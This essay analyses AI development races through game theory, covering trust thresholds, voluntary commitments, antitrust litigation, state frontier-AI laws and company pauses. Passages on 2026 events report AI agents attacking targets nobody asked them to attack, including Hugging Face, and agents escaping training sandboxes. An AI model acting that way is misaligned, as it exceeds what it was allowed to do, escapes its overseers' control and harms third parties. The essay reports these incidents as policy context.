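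Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Superintelligence is AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly everything, and people who favor racing assume it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if so, racing is dangerous even for the leading country. Its rival might attack before the system is finished, it might lose control of such a powerful system, and the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government. Each country would therefore prefer to hold back if it were sure the other would.

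Their argument is strong on its own assumptions, but it leaves open how much trust the two countries need. Their numerical example sets *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 2 and *d* = 1, which gives a threshold of only 11 percent. (Their printed table seems to swap *b* and *c*, which would make cooperation best in every case.) In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will race, and it would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too.

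Katzke and Futerman propose verification, which leaves the payoffs unchanged but lets each side see that the other is complying. They acknowledge a problem described by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, which is that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose military secrets. AI companies would similarly worry about exposing trade secrets.

Fudenberg and Koh provide some support for the stag hunt among companies that care only about profit. In one of their examples, a company slightly ahead of its rival earns 0.345 by racing, in units of its starting profit. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader earns 0.340. Their formulas imply that it would earn about 0.370 if the rival slowed down too. The leader should therefore slow down if it sees at least a 17 percent chance that the rival will follow.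 The payoffs are invented, but they show that a company that expects no response may refuse to slow down first, even when it would lose little by doing so.

Grace argues that there may be no dilemma. No treaty is needed to stop people from eating sand, because hardly anyone wants to. If powerful AI would probably destroy whoever built it, good information might be enough to stop people from building it. Companies are racing, but in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) she points out that this doesn't show that racing is in their interest. She compares them to cities that each drag a wooden horse through their gates for fear that their enemies will get one first, without knowing whether it contains treasure or soldiers. Askell and colleagues also concede that some situations only look like collective action problems.

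In Grace's simple game, however, the dilemma disappears only when the chance of disaster is above 90 percent, and Grace says few people are that pessimistic. Making the disaster worse does not lower that figure, because a player who holds back while the other builds faces the same disaster and also loses the race.

Grace has a better argument for cases where the risk is lower, because safety research can also help a rival. In one of her examples, AI built without safety work has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the rival does no safety work. Putting everything into safety cuts a player's chance of finishing first from 50 percent to zero, but it is still the player's best choice because half of its safety work carries over to the rival's AI. This result depends on the rival using that work, and Grace says her models "probably aren't very good".

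Demis Hassabis's support for a pause that every competitor joins does not settle the question either, because companies in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer a general pause to a general race. A better test would be whether a company would keep to the pause if it could secretly break it.

Which game companies face may also differ from one decision to the next. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how language models behave in such games, treats races to build more capable systems as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. This seems sensible, because a company that holds back a better model may lose customers to its rivals, while one that adopts a common standard for reporting accidents risks much less.

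### How people play, and what pledges might add

We can compare the trust threshold with people's behavior in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment. In each round, two players chose Safe or Unsafe. They earned 1 each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and players who tied split it, but a winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The race lasted nine rounds on average. If players had to choose one action for the whole race, their expected payoffs would be as follows.

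| Maximum risk | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5 | 109 | 61 | No amount is enough |
| 60% | 59 | 5 | 49 | 27 | 68% |
| 90% | 59 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 3% |

On this calculation, players should have been far more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but the experiment found no significant difference. This is some evidence that people don't weigh payoffs as the 2019 model assumes. It isn't conclusive, because players could change their action every round, and a single Unsafe step was enough to beat someone who always played Safe.

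Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for some of this in a computer simulation in which successful strategies spread by imitation. The most successful strategy was to play Unsafe throughout at 10 percent, to start Unsafe and then copy the opponent at 60 percent, and to start Safe and then copy at 90 percent. The human players also seem to have done some copying. When a player had just chosen Safe and was level with the opponent, an Unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next, which resembles the spiral of distrust more than a careful calculation of risk.

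Language models are a poor substitute for human players here. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same race with seven models and two to five players in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Models that chose Unsafe at similar rates reacted quite differently to their opponents. A model could also recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate the payoffs, so its choices are weak evidence of what a company would do.

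Han and his co-authors have also studied promises. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), two teams race over many rounds and share the market in proportion to their speed. Each team either always takes precautions or never does. Before the race, the teams may choose to promise each other to act safely, and a team that breaks its promise incurs a penalty. According to a later overview, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), this arrangement produced high levels of whatever behavior was best for the group.

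In the 2019 model, such a promise affects two factors. The penalty lowers *c* for a company that breaks its word, and the offer to make the promise gives its rival a reason to raise *p*. Both effects work only if the rival can detect a breach and someone can collect the penalty.

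## The four proposed ways out, and how they have fared

Askell and colleagues end their paper with four strategies for making cooperation more likely. AI companies and others could correct mistaken beliefs about the race, do research together, let outsiders see more of how companies build AI, and reward or punish companies for how careful they are. The paper links the third strategy, openness, to every factor in its model except Shared Upside, and the other three to all five factors, so the factors offer little help in choosing a strategy. It may be more useful to compare what each requires companies to give up. A chief executive can endorse a shared goal quickly, while a company that admits inspectors or delays a model gives up secrets or revenue. By December 2026, AI companies had made many endorsements but had rarely made sacrifices of this kind.

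### Correcting beliefs about the race

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield think three beliefs make cooperation harder: that companies can safely ignore the risks, that only doing better than rivals matters, and that companies' interests conflict more than they really do. Correcting a company's overestimate of what it gains by cutting corners may be enough to make it cooperate. Companies also need to know that their rivals share their concerns, which gives them reason to trust each other more. The 2019 paper gives the example of the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, whose signatories promised to avoid an arms race, but describes such promises as still abstract.

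By this standard, 2026 was a good year. In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a joint statement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They plainly described a collective action problem, acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*), and asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI development.

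Then, on September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. He had not wanted a pause in 2023, he explained, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Sam Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

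These endorsements were easy to make, and even companies in a prisoner's dilemma would like everyone to slow down. The four men may not have endorsed the same thing. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and that it requires limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". In his reply, as Huamani quotes it, Altman welcomed a federal framework of "consistent safety requirements", which a company could satisfy without slowing down.

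Amodei also wants to gain time without giving up the United States' lead in AI over China. Unless Chinese developers slow down too, each year of delay uses up a year of that lead, so American companies can wait on their own only as long as the lead lasts. His plan includes coordination with authoritarian governments as its third and probably hardest step. In November, Amodei repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Askell and colleagues count an "unwarranted focus on relative gains" among the beliefs to correct. Amodei would presumably answer that his focus is warranted, and better information about shared interests will not settle that, because the disagreement is about what China would do with a lead.

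The campaign failed to persuade President Trump, at least at first. Two days after the essay appeared, he dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

### Joint research and competition law

If companies solve safety problems together, each one has less work to do to be careful. A careful company then loses less when its rival cuts corners (Low Exposure), and a careless one saves less (Low Advantage). Askell and colleagues suggest joint work on formal proofs about how AI systems behave, on shared tests and safety datasets, and on defenses against faked audio and video. They add that any such work must comply with antitrust law. Researchers who work with a rival's staff also get a better idea of what the rival is doing.

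Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said on September 15 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, Claims Journal reports. The talks produced a plan for a standards body rather than research. Lehane saw no need for an antitrust exemption and compared the talks to airlines' cooperation on safety. Amodei was less confident and had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

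Three days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to Huamani, they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mainly through the public statements of September 12, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own for safety, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

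The plaintiffs have to show that there was an agreement. American antitrust law does not forbid competitors from doing the same thing independently, and four executives praising an idea in public is weak evidence of an agreement. Lehane's remark that private talks had been going on for weeks may be more useful to the plaintiffs, although he did not mention SpaceXAI.

If the companies made an agreement, saying they did it for safety is a poor defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous engineering, but the court held that competitors cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The 2019 paper's argument is uncomfortably close to the one the court rejected. The companies would do better to argue that a particular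 safety standard improves the product, as a common standard for brakes might.

The airline comparison therefore fits only some kinds of cooperation. Airlines share accident reports, but they don't make agreements about how quickly to introduce better aircraft. Sharing information about dangerous behavior in AI models looks like sharing accident reports, while a joint limit on the speed of progress looks more like the kind of agreement airlines don't make. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would have protected only information sharing, covering loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. By mid-September it had become part of the annual defense bill, according to a person Claims Journal cites.

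Opponents also suspect the companies' motives. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. The 2019 paper's answer, that companies should cooperate only on safety, is reasonable, but an agreement to limit the pace of research would still restrict competition in research. Companies probably can't make such an agreement unless the government permits it, as Amodei argues.

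The lawsuit supports Felstead's warning about the assist clause in OpenAI's Charter. Even these plaintiffs would let OpenAI decide on its own to stop competing, but they would probably challenge an agreement with the rival it meant to help.

If the plaintiffs are right, a company may legally be careful alone, but it may not first get its rivals to promise to be careful too. In the 2019 model, being careful alone is the outcome companies fear most in a stag hunt.

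### Letting outsiders look

Openness should mainly increase trust, by letting companies check one another's claims. Askell and colleagues mention publishing the reasons for a release, admitting visitors to a laboratory and paying outsiders to find flaws. They don't want companies to reveal everything, since some code and models would be dangerous in the wrong hands. They recommend opening up in small steps, so that neither side risks much at once.

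Amodei's first step in September was of this kind. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. By November, Amodei wrote, the evaluators had begun work, and a White House document, the Accord on Super Intelligence, had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

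This is one of the few commitments of 2026 that a company has visibly begun to carry out, but it is one-sided. If the evaluators report that Anthropic is careful, OpenAI has a reason to trust Anthropic more, but Anthropic learns nothing about OpenAI. Each company can reach its trust threshold only if the other has evaluators it believes.

OpenAI has put more emphasis on shared measurements. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on September 21, called for common measurements and incident reports "for better collective action". In late November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure of capability and published the company's scores. A week later, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would have to show that they have adequate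 safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂, …, *qₙ*, its perplexity is

(*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *qₙ*)^(−1/*n*).

For example, a model that gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 on them, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower score. (In practice, models predict fragments of words.)

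Perplexity takes little compute to measure, doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, and changes smoothly as models improve, so companies could set a limit anywhere along the scale. But scores are comparable only if companies use the same text and count it in the same units. A model that saw the test passages in training will look better than it is. Further training can also make a model much better at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and a limit on perplexity alone would miss that.

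A deeper difficulty is that perplexity measures how capable a model is, not how carefully its developer treats it. If published scores show that two companies are level, both may cut back on safety, as in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model, unless they have already agreed on a limit. Embedded evaluators avoid this problem if they report on safety practices but not on capabilities.

Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Without a checker, a rival cannot confirm that the model a company scored was its strongest, that the test was clean, or that the company stopped training when it reached the limit. So far, perplexity is a proposal for what to measure, and no one has yet arranged access to competitors' unreleased models, which is the harder part of verification.

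### Rewards, penalties and regulators

The remaining strategy is to change the payoffs directly. Askell and colleagues list several ways to do this: public praise and criticism, money from governments or customers, legal penalties, and rewards specific to AI, such as early access to the newest computing hardware. They also discuss self-regulation, in which an industry sets and polices its own rules, and compare two American examples.

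Nuclear plant owners that join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations have to accept inspections and share what they learn about good practice. The chemical industry's program, Responsible Care, is generally considered less successful. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that the nuclear institute has government backing and Responsible Care does not. The institute works under an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can supervise the program and punish violations in ways that matter to plant owners.

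Two industries are not much evidence, and they differ in other ways. American nuclear plants mostly belonged to local monopolies when the institute began, so their owners lost few customers by being careful or by telling one another about their problems. An accident at one plant also threatened public support for all of them. AI companies may share that risk, but they compete much more directly, so they probably need an outside regulator more than the nuclear industry did.

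Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it is modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Unless the new body gets a government supervisor too, it will resemble Responsible Care more than the nuclear institute.

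This was the companies' fallback. The White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. That account comes from *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The new body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out what companies' existing voluntary promises require, and accredit auditors.

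Those tasks are useful, and accredited auditors would address part of the verification problem. But 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, though the standards might cover them later. A careful company would still have to worry about rivals outside the scheme. Some people in the industry worry instead that the standards will keep smaller competitors out of the market.

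American states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

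These laws seem more likely to increase trust than to change what companies gain by cutting corners. For the smallest company New York covers, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, probably less than it could gain by cutting corners while a rival is careful. Reports and audits could still matter a great deal, because they give customers, courts and rivals information to act on. It is too early for the New York and Illinois laws to have changed anyone's conduct.

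In November, Amodei proposed something stronger, federal legislation based on five principles. Three would make companies assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The other two concern pacing in general and a limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds the next with less and less human involvement. Such a law would address the main weakness of voluntary pacing, because a company that slowed down would know that its American rivals had to do the same. It would also avoid the antitrust problem. But it would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei presented his proposal as an early outline.

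### What companies have done alone

Until such a law exists, a company that wants to slow down has to do so without any assurance that its rivals will too. Two decisions in 2026 give some idea of how companies see that choice.

In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In its original 2023 safety policy, the company had promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It argued for the change on the grounds that if a careful developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. In November, critics cited this decision in a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

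Anthropic's reasoning fits the 2019 model well. It had concluded that being careful alone brought too little benefit to the public or to itself. The argument has some force, since a company that drops out also loses its influence over the others. But every company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause. A company with large commercial interests would also like the argument to be true, which is a reason to examine it closely.

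Amodei's account of Anthropic's strategy suggests that a company can sometimes benefit from being careful alone. He describes a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and rivals copy it to avoid losing staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in it. If so, good practice raises the payoff from cooperating when rivals do not. But Amodei is an interested party, and the claim seems most plausible for practices that require little sacrifice. He adds that the strategy works better for the leading company, which gives a careful company a reason to race, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

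In September, by contrast, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, the closed environment in which the company was training it. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". It may not have been OpenAI's first, since a Fortune headline of September 26, 2026 described the company as pausing training for a second time after another escape.

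This is better evidence than any endorsement, because OpenAI gave something up while its rivals were free to continue. It counts against the bleakest version of the race to the bottom, in which no company can ever risk stopping. But the escape endangered OpenAI itself, and a worse one could have brought lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers. A company may stop to protect itself in an emergency and still be unwilling to spend an extra six months on tests when nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI drew a similar lesson, arguing that companies need shared rules so that the cautious ones don't fall behind.
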